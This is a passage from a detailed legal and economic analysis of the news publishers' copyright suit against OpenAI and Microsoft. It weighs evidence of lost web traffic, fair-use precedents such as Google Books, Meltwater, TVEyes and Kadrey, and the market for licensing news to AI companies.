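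The 39.8 per cent figure applies only to searches with an overview, which were about two in five, so it is not the share of traffic that publishers lost. Over all searches, the group that saw overviews made about 19 per cent fewer clicks, and a little of that gap comes from searches where the difference could easily be chance. The clicks also went to websites of every kind, not just news. If a newspaper got 30 per cent of its visits from Google, and the overviews affected its readers as they did the average participant, it would lose about 6 per cent of its total visits.

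Google has argued that clicks made after seeing an overview are of higher quality. In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen checked how long people stayed on sites and how often they went straight back to Google, and found no meaningful difference between the groups, according to PPC Land. The lost visits were therefore apparently about as good as the ones that remained. The drop in visits was clear for searches for information, but not for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something. This supports the suspicion that Bing's homepage searches account for part of the gap with Copilot.

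A well-run experiment can miss a small loss. Agarwal and Sen found that, on searches without an overview, the people whose overviews had been removed made 1.18 more clicks over two weeks than the others, who averaged about 35. The margin of error was nearly eight clicks in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a real change of 10 per cent. People visit any one newspaper much less often than they click on websites in general, so a small loss at a single publisher is even harder to detect. Agarwal and Sen did not estimate the effect for individual news sites.

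OpenAI can fairly object that the experiment tested a Google product. ChatGPT doesn't put its answer on top of a page of search results, and people use it for many things they would never have searched for. Google's AI Mode is more like ChatGPT, and people in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search session, against 0.52 for those using ordinary Google with its AI overviews. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were not a random group, and Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. The experiment makes it plausible that ChatGPT reduces visits to publishers' sites, but it doesn't show whether the plaintiffs lost any.

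### The fall in visits to news sites

Other research on Google also suggests that overviews reduce clicks, though the studies had weaker designs. The search analytics company Ahrefs estimated in April 2025 that overviews cut clicks to the top-ranked page by 34.5 per cent, and raised its estimate to 58 per cent in February 2026. Pew Research Center found that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared, though Google disputed the method. PPC Land, which collected these results, points out that none of the studies could rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Google also shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so comparing searches with and without them partly compares different kinds of question.

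A low click rate can mislead in the same way as a high crawl-to-referral ratio. In a month of browsing data from 900 American adults, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 per cent of visits to results pages that had one. Websites didn't necessarily lose a reader in the other 99 per cent, because many people would have clicked on nothing without the overview and some clicked on an ordinary link further down the page. In the experiment, 54 per cent of the affected searches ended without a visit to an outside site even after the extension had removed the overview.

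Publishers report losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, the trade association that Kint runs, in which the median publisher's visits from Google search were 10 per cent lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a decline as a gain. The association represents companies with an interest in the result. The gains matter for this case because a single average, whether of referrals or of the crawl-to-referral ratio, would hide the differences between publishers.

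The broadest figures, which cover visits from every source, are estimates by the company Similarweb of US traffic to roughly 100 leading news sites. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts a 30 per cent drop in these visits, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026.

The decline is measured from November 2024, the month of the US presidential election. Cloudflare saw visits from Google to news sites peak on 5 and 6 November that year. The decline would probably be smaller if measured from an ordinary month.

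Some of the lost traffic may also have causes other than AI. In the Axios newsletter *Link economy breaks*, Fischer (2026) reports that direct traffic has fallen by 25 per cent. Direct visitors type in a site's address or use a bookmark, so they bypass Google's results page and its summaries. Some of those who stopped visiting may now open ChatGPT instead, but others may have turned to video or lost interest in the news after the election. Visits from social media have fallen too. Fischer adds that referrals from AI products are growing but remain far too few to offset the losses.

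Unlike the crawl-to-referral ratio, the combined traffic total for 100 news sites is evidence that news sites have fewer visitors. But the total doesn't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of Google's AI Overviews or the political calendar, and it can't show whether the Denver Post or a competitor lost visitors.

### What is known about ChatGPT itself

In *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, Southern (2026) reports on a 2026 research paper that links a 9 per cent drop in traditional search to wider access to ChatGPT's search function. The paper also compares how often ChatGPT and Google send people to websites, which is a much better basis than crawling for a claim like Prince's.

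Searches can fall without a matching fall in visits to newspapers. The searches that moved to ChatGPT may have been ones that rarely led to a news site, such as requests for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. If they were typical searches, a newspaper that gets 30 per cent of its visits from search would lose 9 per cent of those visits, or 2.7 per cent of its total, before counting any readers ChatGPT sent to it. For a site with 100 million visits a year, that is 2.7 million visits.

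Avi Goldfarb's study for OpenAI, by contrast, found that starting to use ChatGPT made no difference to people's visits to the plaintiffs' sites. In such a study, the researcher usually compares how each person's visits changed after they started using ChatGPT with how visits changed among people who had not started. If visits to the Times fell by 5 per cent in both groups, ChatGPT probably wasn't the cause.

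Whatever its faults, Goldfarb's study is better evidence than Prince's ratio for deciding whether the publishers lost readers to OpenAI, because it addresses the right question. It concerns ChatGPT rather than Google, the plaintiffs' sites rather than the whole web, and the visits people would otherwise have made.

OpenAI doesn't describe the publishers' criticisms of the study in its brief, and PayAuthors doesn't mention the study in its summary of the publishers' October opposition. But studies of this type have some familiar weaknesses, and a judge would want to know how Goldfarb dealt with them.

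People choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who starts a job that involves a lot of research might take up ChatGPT and read more news in the same month, and the extra reading would hide any visits that ChatGPT replaced. Someone else might adopt ChatGPT after growing tired of the news, and the study would then exaggerate the loss. Goldfarb could reduce this problem by matching people with similar habits, but he could not remove it as a random draw does.

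Before ChatGPT could search the web, it was a poor substitute for that day's newspaper. A study that averages people who adopted it in 2023 with people who adopted it in 2025 could therefore find little effect even if the later version was taking readers from publishers. The public brief doesn't give the period Goldfarb studied.

It also gives no margin of error, so we can't tell how large a loss "no impact" rules out. Suppose the people in the data visit the Times ten times a month on average, and the estimate is accurate to within half a visit. The study could then rule out a loss of 10 per cent, but not the 2.7 per cent suggested by the research on search. The two findings are therefore compatible, unless Goldfarb's sample was large enough to detect a change that small.

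His results are also less informative about the smaller plaintiffs. In a footnote, OpenAI says there was too little data on individuals for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so Goldfarb examined their overall web traffic instead and again found no impact. Overall traffic to a small investigative site can double when one story spreads, which makes a modest loss to ChatGPT very hard to see. For a large group such as Ziff Davis, an average over all its sites could hide a loss of readers at a health advice site if a games site gained readers at the same time.

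The unsealed filings contain a different sort of evidence. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved, according to Davies and Guaglione. He called this an existential threat to publishers. Turley knows more than most people about how ChatGPT is used, so his statement is evidence that at least some users have stopped reading the news because of it. But the statement is partly a prediction, and he did not say how many visits publishers had lost. A product can be a good substitute for news sites before many of their readers have switched to it.

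### Few visitors for the pages taken

The ratio does support a narrower complaint, that OpenAI's products send few visitors to websites for the number of pages its bots request. Even on news sites, excluding the training crawler and assuming Cloudflare missed half the clicks, OpenAI's bots requested roughly 10 pages for every visit its products sent.

The crawl-to-referral ratio is reasonable evidence against any suggestion that the links in ChatGPT's answers already compensate publishers, at least for the average site that uses Cloudflare.

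The ratio does not show whether referrals are few compared with the readers lost. In the worked example, ChatGPT sent the news site 100 visitors, and the ratio is 1,500 regardless of how many people ChatGPT kept away. If it kept 10,000 away, the referrals replaced 1 per cent of the loss. If it kept 50 away, and the 100 visitors would not otherwise have come, the site gained 50 readers overall.

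## Would lost visits count as market harm in copyright law?

If OpenAI is right that losing readers who only wanted facts is not a copyright harm, most of the publishers' lost visits might not count under the fourth fair use factor, even with proof that ChatGPT caused the losses.

That argument rests largely on the Google Books case, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court whose rulings Judge Stein must follow.

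### Sales lost to a snippet

Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search the text. Each search showed up to three snippets from a book, each three lines long. The authors' experts ran many searches and pieced together as much as 16 per cent of one book. The authors argued that some people would read a snippet instead of buying the book.

The court agreed that this would happen but ruled for Google anyway, because even the certainty of some lost sales was not enough unless the copying had a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market. It also reasoned that a sale may be lost because a snippet supplies a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. A student who wants to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find it in a snippet and never open the biography. The biographer would lose a reader, but Google could lawfully have told the student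 the year.

OpenAI relies on both points, for training and for live retrieval. It also compares the 16 per cent with the average of under 4.4 per cent that the publishers' experts extracted from the articles they could partly reproduce. The comparison favours OpenAI, but the average can be low even if a model repeated a few articles at length. The experts tested what the models had kept from training, so their results are weak evidence about an answer that ChatGPT writes just after fetching the page.

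The court said such losses will "generally" involve interests that copyright doesn't protect, which leaves room for exceptions. When OpenAI's brief in the news cases quotes that sentence, it adds the word "only" after "generally occur", which makes the rule sound stricter. The government's statement and OpenAI's brief against the book authors both quote it without the added word.

The ruling applies less clearly to news than to books. ChatGPT can cover the main points of a 600-word news story in 150 words, whereas nine lines seldom replace a 300-page biography. The publishers can therefore argue that they lose a larger share of their readers than the authors did. But more of those readers probably came for facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

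Suppose that nine million of the ten million lost visits would have come from readers who wanted a fact, 800,000 from readers who were satisfied by a close paraphrase and 200,000 from readers who were satisfied by copied passages. On OpenAI's reading, the court would count the 200,000, and perhaps the 800,000 if the paraphrases were close enough to infringe. If the publishers' sites receive 500 million visits a year, the total loss is 2 per cent but the part that counts is at most 0.2 per cent, which a court might not consider meaningful. The crawl-to-referral ratio doesn't show how many of the lost visits belong in each group.

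### Services that delivered the work itself

Courts in New York have rejected fair use when a service gave its users more of the original:

| Case | What users received | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books (2015) | Up to three short snippets per search | Yes |
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | Headlines and extracts from news stories | No |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | An unlimited number of television clips | No |
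| *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) | Whole books, free | No |

TVEyes recorded television channels around the clock and let paying clients search the broadcasts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit accepted that the search was useful, but the clips gave clients nearly everything they might have wanted from Fox's programmes. The court also rejected the idea that anyone may freely copy news reports because they are factual. That helps the publishers against the broadest version of OpenAI's argument about facts, because a report's being factual doesn't excuse a company for copying its wording.

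The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the copies online. These loans clearly substituted for the publisher's own ebook, because the borrower got the complete text.

OpenAI's brief in the authors' cases (2026) distinguishes ChatGPT from TVEyes and the Internet Archive, which it describes as services that simply republished other people's expression. The distinction is fair for most of what the experts found in ChatGPT conversations, where copied passages were very rare. It is less convincing for a tool like Article Reader, if that tool gives people the substance of a subscribers-only article in language close to the original.

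### What the click-through rates showed in Meltwater

*Meltwater* resembles the Times case more closely, because it involved news, scraping and links. Meltwater's software copied stories from news websites and sent business customers reports on topics they had chosen. Each item usually contained a headline, the opening words of the story, a sentence around the search term and a link. Meltwater said it was a kind of search engine that helped people find the news.

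Judge Denise Cote tested this claim by looking at how often Meltwater's customers followed the links. They clicked through well under 1 per cent of the time, compared with more than half for Google News. She concluded that Meltwater was replacing news sites rather than leading people to them.

A click-through rate divides clicks by the number of times people saw an extract or a link, so the amount of crawling doesn't affect it. Suppose a service's bots request 100,000 pages, the service shows customers 50,000 extracts, and the customers click 50 links. The click-through rate is 0.1 per cent and the crawl-to-referral ratio is 2,000 to 1. If the bots request every page twice, the ratio rises to 4,000 to 1 and the click-through rate stays the same.

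Each extract counted in the *Meltwater* click-through rate had a potential reader who could open the story, whereas a crawl may have no reader. Cote's figures also described the specific service she was judging, while Prince's ratio describes OpenAI's dealings with websites in general. Microsoft's records of clicks from Copilot are much closer to the evidence in *Meltwater*, though they don't cover ChatGPT.

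Even Cote's figures didn't show how many visits news sites had lost. She used them mainly to decide the purpose of Meltwater's service, which is part of the first fair use factor. The publishers could use the ratio in a similarly limited way. OpenAI presents Browse as a research tool that links people to its sources, and a small number of referrals is some evidence that most people don't use it for those links.

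ChatGPT also differs from Meltwater in mostly answering in new words, which favours OpenAI because a low click-through rate might mean only that people got the facts they wanted. Meltwater's extracts were in the news organisations' own words, so customers who didn't click had often been satisfied by copied text. Stein also doesn't have to follow Cote's decision, which came from a trial court two years before Google Books.

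### Stein's ruling on summaries

In an April 2025 opinion in the Southern District of New York case *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Stein considered whether chatbots' summaries of news could themselves infringe copyright. The question arose from a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, which had attached examples of what it called "abridgments", mostly bullet-point summaries of its articles by ChatGPT and Copilot.

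The legal test is whether an ordinary observer would think one work was copied from the other. When a work mixes protected wording with unprotected facts, the court compares only the protected parts. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The facts they shared were not enough to meet the test, so he permanently dismissed this part of the center's claim.

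OpenAI now argues that Judge Stein has already rejected the publishers' claim that its models infringe by summarising facts. His ruling covered only the examples in one exhibit to one plaintiff's complaint, and he repeated the rule that a writer can own the particular words used to present facts.

One of the precedents he relied on, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), involved a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles. The Second Circuit found that most of the abstracts in dispute infringed because they followed the originals' structure and phrasing too closely. A ChatGPT answer that goes through an article paragraph by paragraph could infringe for the same reason, even if it never repeats a long run of words.

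Later in 2025 Stein let the book authors proceed with a claim about ChatGPT's outputs. According to Particle News' *Judge Lets Authors’ Download and Output Claims Proceed Against OpenAI*, he held that a reasonable jury could find some outputs substantially similar to the authors' works, including summaries and an outline for a sequel to George R.R. Martin's novels. The two rulings are compatible because a novelist invents the characters and events that a plot summary repeats, while a reporter doesn't invent the result of a council vote. News organisations also publish columns, reviews and long narratives, and the April ruling doesn't settle how closely ChatGPT may follow those.

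In the April opinion, Stein also held that federal copyright law overrides the publishers' claims for "hot news" misappropriation, a state-law doctrine that can stop a rival from taking fresh news that someone else paid to gather. If the fourth factor doesn't count the loss of readers who get the facts elsewhere, the publishers can't recover for that loss as hot news either.

Stein was deciding whether a summary infringed, not whether losing a reader to a lawful summary counts as harm under the fourth factor. Google Books suggests that it doesn't. But the publishers can reply that they are suing over OpenAI's copying of complete articles, and that the statute covers the effect of that copying on the market and doesn't expressly require the harm to come through an infringing output. The market dilution theory builds on this argument.

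### Kadrey and market dilution

Judge Chhabria set out the theory in June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of Meta's language models. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A company copies books to train a model.
2. People use the model to produce huge numbers of competing works, quickly and cheaply.
3. The competition reduces sales of human-written books, and with them the incentive to write.
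4. The model gained this ability partly from the books it copied, so the damage is an effect of the copying, even if no machine-written book resembles any particular original.

Chhabria wrote that it "can't be right" to excuse the copying just because the competing works don't themselves infringe, according to Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026). Meta still won because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of harm. His account of dilution was therefore unnecessary to the result and doesn't bind other judges. As the U.S. Department of Justice points out, he also acknowledged that this kind of indirect substitution had never made a difference in an earlier case.

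The publishers quote his suggestion that news may be more vulnerable to this competition than other kinds of writing. He thought AI books were unlikely to take many sales from famous authors, whose readers want those authors in particular. Someone who searches for tonight's election result may not care who wrote the article. News also loses most of its value within days, and a rival that rewrites a story within minutes can take readers before then.

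This argument creates a problem for the publishers, since news is easy to replace largely because readers want the facts, and under Google Books, losing those readers generally doesn't count as market harm. The theory may work better for recipes, product reviews and lifestyle articles, where a site can generate a passable substitute without any original reporting.

According to Axios, the Times also argues that the authors in *Kadrey* and *Bartz* lost because they didn't show that AI outputs competed with their books. The news plaintiffs have tried to gather such evidence. In September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025), they asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how "pink slime" sites use its models, saying that these sites divert traffic and revenue from reputable publishers.

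Dilution is difficult to measure. In the authors' cases, OpenAI's economist Gregory Leonard compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used for training. He found no significant difference. This is useful evidence against harm to particular books, but large numbers of machine-written novels would presumably reduce sales in both groups, so the comparison could miss that harm. Goldfarb's study of news traffic may have a similar limitation. If he compared people who adopted ChatGPT with people who didn't, he would not detect a shift to machine-written news sites that occurred in both groups. Leonard also found no general fall in the authors' sales after OpenAI launched its products, which is harder for the authors to explain away.

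### The objections to dilution

OpenAI's main legal objection is that copyright has always allowed competition from works that don't copy protected expression. It cites *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court said that a parody may destroy demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright law recognises. OpenAI adds that such a loss doesn't count, however large it is. It also quotes a leading copyright treatise that calls the theory "nuts".

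Judge William Alsup rejected the same idea in *Bartz v. Anthropic* two days before the *Kadrey* ruling. He compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce many competing works.

The U.S. Department of Justice similarly argues that a new work doesn't cause the relevant kind of harm merely by belonging to the same genre as an old one, just as a poet can't own the sonnet or the limerick. If sharing a genre counted as harm, the copyright owner of one detective novel could in effect claim protection against all new detective novels. The department thinks Congress should decide whether AI calls for a different rule.

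Sag objects that individual rights are a poor fit for such "speculative collective harms". A million machine-written articles might hurt journalism in general, but each publisher is suing over its own works and would have trouble showing that training on a particular article caused any of the damage. If OpenAI had trained on nothing from The Intercept, for example, its models could probably still write news, and The Intercept would face almost the same competition. This seems a better objection than the comparison with schoolchildren, because it still applies when we consider how much a model can produce.

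The publishers can partly answer this objection with the rule that courts also consider the market harm that would result if copying like the defendants' became widespread. Leaving one publisher's articles out of the training data might make no difference, but leaving out all news might. However, the defendants' experts say the models didn't need news to generalise.

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a view of market harm similar to this theory. The Justice Department says the court owes that view no deference.

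The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training did not involve this kind of flood. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool. Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for much the same purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

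The decision helps the publishers more on ordinary substitution than on dilution. They can argue that OpenAI, like Ross, used a company's work to build a product that competes with that company. OpenAI can reply that its models do many things besides answer questions about the news. Stein isn't bound by the Third Circuit, and the Second Circuit precedents on facts and expression make dilution a hard argument to win in his court.

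### Who has to prove what

Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove it. OpenAI accepts this, citing the Second Circuit's 2025 decision in *Romanova v. Amilus*. But it says, citing *Hachette*, that the copyright owner must first identify a market that the law protects and that the copying has harmed. PayAuthors reports that the publishers' October opposition maintains that the defendants bear the burden on market harm. The two sides disagree over how much the publishers must show before OpenAI has to disprove harm.

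The answer has depended on how obviously the copy substituted for the original. In *Hachette*, the publishers offered no sales data of their own, and the Internet Archive's experts said there was no harm. The publishers still won, because a free copy of a whole book plainly competes with the book. In April 2026, by contrast, the Third Circuit found that the website UpCodes was probably making fair use of technical standards that had become part of building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that decision to the standards organisation's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* also lost for lack of evidence, although Meta had the burden of proving fair use.

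A ChatGPT answer is usually a less obvious substitute for an article than a scanned book is for the original, so the publishers can't safely rely on common sense as Hachette did. They may need figures to show market harm, and the crawl-to-referral ratio is weak evidence of it.

The crawl-to-referral ratio gives very little support to the publishers' own motion. To win it, they must show that no reasonable jury could find the facts OpenAI needs. Goldfarb's study would give a jury a reason to find that ChatGPT took no readers, and the ratio can't contradict the study because the ratio doesn't measure lost readers.

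To oppose OpenAI's motion, the publishers need only show a genuine dispute about a fact that matters. The ratio alone probably doesn't create one about lost readers, for the same reason. It could add a little to stronger evidence, such as flaws in Goldfarb's method or the statement by the head of ChatGPT that OpenAI's products are largely substitutive.

OpenAI also gains little by discrediting the ratio, since showing that the true figure is 150 wouldn't prove that readers kept visiting the Times. If a jury hears all the evidence and thinks it equally likely that ChatGPT did and didn't reduce visits, OpenAI has failed to prove that there was no loss. But that failure may not matter if the visits in doubt all came from people who wanted facts. Judge Stein decides whether those visits count, because that is a question of law.

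### Prince's remark as evidence

Under the federal rules of evidence, a statement made outside court is hearsay if a party uses it to prove that what it says is true, and courts generally exclude hearsay. A news report of Prince's remark in Cannes contains two layers of hearsay: the reporter's account of what Prince said, and Prince's account of what Cloudflare had measured. The exception for statements by an opposing party doesn't apply, because Cloudflare is not a party. A court would therefore probably not admit the press report alone at trial as proof of the ratio.

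The rules are more flexible at summary judgment. If OpenAI objects to the figure, the publishers can respond that they could prove the same fact at trial in an admissible form. There are several ways they might do so:

- A Cloudflare employee who knows how the company calculates the ratio could testify, and its traffic records might qualify for the exception for business records.
- The publishers could argue that Radar falls under the exception for published compilations that the public or people in a particular trade generally rely on, such as market price lists.
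- An expert could use the data in forming an opinion, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it and the expert's own method is sound.

Any of these would probably change the number, because Cloudflare's own data don't match Prince's round figure. OpenAI's lawyers could also ask a Cloudflare witness about the much lower ratio for news sites. If the publishers didn't name a Cloudflare witness during discovery, Stein could refuse to let them add one now.

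OpenAI could also object to the ratio's relevance. A judge might decide that an average over so many unrelated websites would mislead a jury more than it would help.

Stein has more freedom when he considers the general background to a legal question, such as how chatbots differ from search engines. He could mention Prince's figure as background without finding that it is accurate or that it describes the plaintiffs' sites.

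## Does the ratio show harm to a licensing market?

Copying costs a publisher a licence fee if OpenAI would otherwise have paid for the articles, even when the publisher loses no readers. The crawl-to-referral ratio seems better suited to this complaint than to the one about lost readers, because a successful crawl makes a copy, and OpenAI would have paid for copies under a licence.

But courts don't treat every unpaid fee as market harm, since anyone who makes fair use of a work uses it without paying.

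### Which unpaid fees count

The leading decision on this question in Judge Stein's circuit is *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.* (1994). The American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers sued the oil company Texaco because its 400 to 500 researchers photocopied articles from scientific journals. Few people bought single articles from the publishers, but a company could buy permission to photocopy articles through the Copyright Clearance Center, which collected fees for many publishers.

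The Second Circuit counted the lost photocopying fees against Texaco, but it limited such claims to fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". For example, a playwright can't claim a lost fee from a critic who quotes a play in a hostile review, because playwrights don't normally sell licences for hostile reviews.

The main objection to counting lost fees is that the reasoning is circular. Suppose a company copies an article and the publisher says it would have charged $100. The publisher lost that $100 only if the copying wasn't fair use, because fair use requires no payment. A court would have to decide whether the copying was fair before counting the $100 as a loss, so it can't use the loss to make that decision.

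The majority in *Texaco* replied that the reasoning would be circular only if the chance to pay for a licence were enough to decide whether the copying was fair. It treated an available licence as one factor that made unpaid copying less fair. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, thought the market for photocopying licences would become established only if courts rejected defences like Texaco's, so the court was relying on a market that its own ruling would help create. The same objection could apply to licences for AI training.

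In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the Second Circuit limited these claims further. A publisher had printed small reproductions of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, after failing to agree on a fee with the owner. The court found fair use. It held that an owner can't claim lost fees in a "transformative market", and that the publisher's payments for other pictures in the book didn't change this. OpenAI relies heavily on this case in its brief against the book authors.

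Stein's view of the first fair use factor may therefore decide much of the licensing dispute. If he finds that training on news articles is highly transformative, then under *Bill Graham* he could not count the unpaid licensing fee as market harm, however many other publishers OpenAI has paid. Otherwise, he could consider those payments under *Texaco*.

### TVEyes and customers who paid

The Second Circuit applied the *Texaco* test again in 2018, in Fox's suit against TVEyes, whose service let clients search and watch recorded television. The court reasoned that TVEyes' success proved that a market existed. Clients paid about $500 a month, and the court thought the market was worth millions of dollars. The court said that by giving clients Fox's programmes without paying Fox, TVEyes was "in effect depriving Fox of licensing revenues from TVEyes or from similar entities", as quoted in the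 U.S. Copyright Office's summary.

Goldman complains in *Video News Aggregator Loses Fair Use Defense* that the court "embraces this circularity". Judge Jacobs, who wrote the opinion, had made the objection himself in *Texaco*.

*TVEyes* is useful to the news publishers because the court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative and still counted the lost licensing fees as market harm. Copyright Alliance's *Exploring the Bounds of Fair Use* points out that the court didn't let the value of the service override the owner's right to exploit the work. The publishers can argue that ChatGPT's paying subscribers, like TVEyes' clients, show that people will pay for a product built on other companies' reporting.

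The comparison with TVEyes is closer for live retrieval than for training, because ChatGPT's subscribers don't see the articles used in training. TVEyes' clients paid to watch Fox's programmes. ChatGPT's subscribers pay for help with code, letters and homework as well as news, so it is hard to say how much of a $20 subscription is payment for news.

### Rulings on licences for AI training

Both California judges who ruled on training with books in June 2025 rejected the authors' claim to lost licence fees. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria said it didn't matter whether a market for such licences existed or was likely to develop, because that market was "not one that the plaintiffs are legally entitled to monopolize". Judge Alsup reached the same conclusion in *Bartz*. Chhabria was sympathetic to the theory of market dilution, so his rejection of the licensing theory doesn't reflect a general reluctance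 to find harm.

Neither judge ruled on live retrieval or news. *Bartz* also left Anthropic facing claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which it settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The settlement released Anthropic from claims over past copying, so the amount isn't the price of a training licence, although it may affect what other companies are willing to pay for one.

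The Times argues that Stein should apply the precedents that bind a New York court, according to Axios. Those include *Texaco* and *TVEyes*, which help the publishers, but also *Bill Graham*, which doesn't.

The publishers' best ruling on training licences comes from an earlier stage of Thomson Reuters' suit against Ross, the legal search start-up. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left the fourth factor to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its legal summaries for AI training. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters, counting harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as to its existing product. MediaLawLetter's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment Against Fair Use Defense in AI Context* (2025) predicted that plaintiffs in the generative AI cases would cite his recognition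 of that market.

Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts that Thomson Reuters refused to sell Ross a licence, and that Ross then got the material through another company. So Bibas recognised a potential market in which the owner had turned away the only known buyer. The test allows this because it covers markets "likely to be developed", but the refusal makes the lost fee rather theoretical.

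The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross in September 2026 doesn't settle whether news publishers have a protected market for training licences, since a court could rule against a company solely because it is a direct competitor. Sag's October brief to Stein cites the decision in its discussion of lawful access, not licensing.

The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report. It said that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed use where licences are available to meet the needs of AI training, but that there is no functioning market to harm where the barriers to licensing some kinds of work are insurmountable. It also thought that retrieving news articles to summarise them was less likely to be transformative than training.

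This approach could produce different answers for a newspaper with a licensing department and an abandoned blog. It also doesn't answer the circularity objection, because a licence can be available for a use that didn't require one. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* objects that finding millions of copyright owners and getting their permission would be daunting for the largest companies and impossible for small ones.

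### What AI companies have agreed to pay for

An AI company may pay a publisher for at least three things. A training licence lets it use articles to build a model. A retrieval licence lets it use or display articles when it answers a question. An access fee gets it through a paywall, into a database or past a block, and may not involve copyright.

The best-known arrangements combine these or charge for them in different ways:

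| Arrangement | Date | What the AI company gets | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | Current and archived articles, for use in answers and to improve its products | Reportedly more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Amazon and The Times | May 2025 | Training, plus summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |
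| Cloudflare's pay per crawl | July 2025 | Admission to a page | Set by each website, per request |
| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | February 2026 | Articles for grounding AI answers | Depends on use |

The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported the prices of the News Corp and Times licensing deals. Amazon reportedly pays the Times a little over 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion a year that the newspaper says it spends on journalism.

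OpenAI has signed deals with more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Hearst and Vox Media. The first, in 2023, were with the Associated Press and Axel Springer. OpenAI's public page about the Times lawsuit gives no prices and describes the deals as partnerships to reach new audiences and build new products, not as payment for permission to train. That description suits OpenAI's defense that training needs no permission, but it may also be accurate for some of the deals.

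A single price for several rights is weak evidence of what any one of them is worth. If Amazon pays the Times $25 million, the parties might privately value the excerpts in Alexa at $20 million and the training at $5 million, or the other way round. If News Corp accepts part of its payment in credits for OpenAI's products, it receives less cash than the deal's total price.

Microsoft's marketplace is easier to interpret, because it charges for use in answers. Neil Vogel, who runs the publisher People Inc., has compared his company's Microsoft deal to an à la carte menu and its OpenAI deal to an all-you-can-eat one. The marketplace is awkward for Microsoft in this lawsuit because the company tells Stein that it can lawfully ground Copilot on news articles without paying, while it runs a market in which AI companies pay publishers for grounding. Under *Bill Graham*, the marketplace is good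 evidence, though not an admission, that a market for live retrieval is "likely to be developed", since Microsoft is developing it.

With Cloudflare's pay per crawl, a website can admit a bot, block it or charge it. A bot that hasn't agreed to pay gets a "payment required" response with the price. If it requests the page again and accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money. In the version launched in July 2025, each site set one price for all its pages. The charge is for access to the page, and other terms determine whether it also covers training on the article.

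These deals mostly began after the copying that prompted the lawsuit. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 by 2020, three years before its first agreement with a news organisation. The publishers can reply that the statute protects potential markets, and that this was evidently one, since companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars in it. That argument is reasonable if the use required a licence, but it can't establish that requirement.

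Stein may also have less evidence about the licensing market than the headlines suggest. In December 2024 the court refused OpenAI and Microsoft's requests for documents on the Times's licensing efforts and on whether a market for training licences existed, according to the Southern District of New York's *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (2025). The companies objected that the refusals contradicted fair use precedent. If the publishers now rely on their licensing deals to prove harm, the defendants can complain that they never had a fair chance to examine those deals.

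### Deals for access and deals to avoid a lawsuit

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) argues that the deals are weak evidence of a wider market. He points to Reddit, which has sold AI companies access to its users' posts. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in those posts and could never sue an AI company for infringing it, so the buyers must be paying for something else, such as a reliable feed of the data. Sag also suggests that several of the news deals are more about delivering articles for live retrieval than about permission to train.

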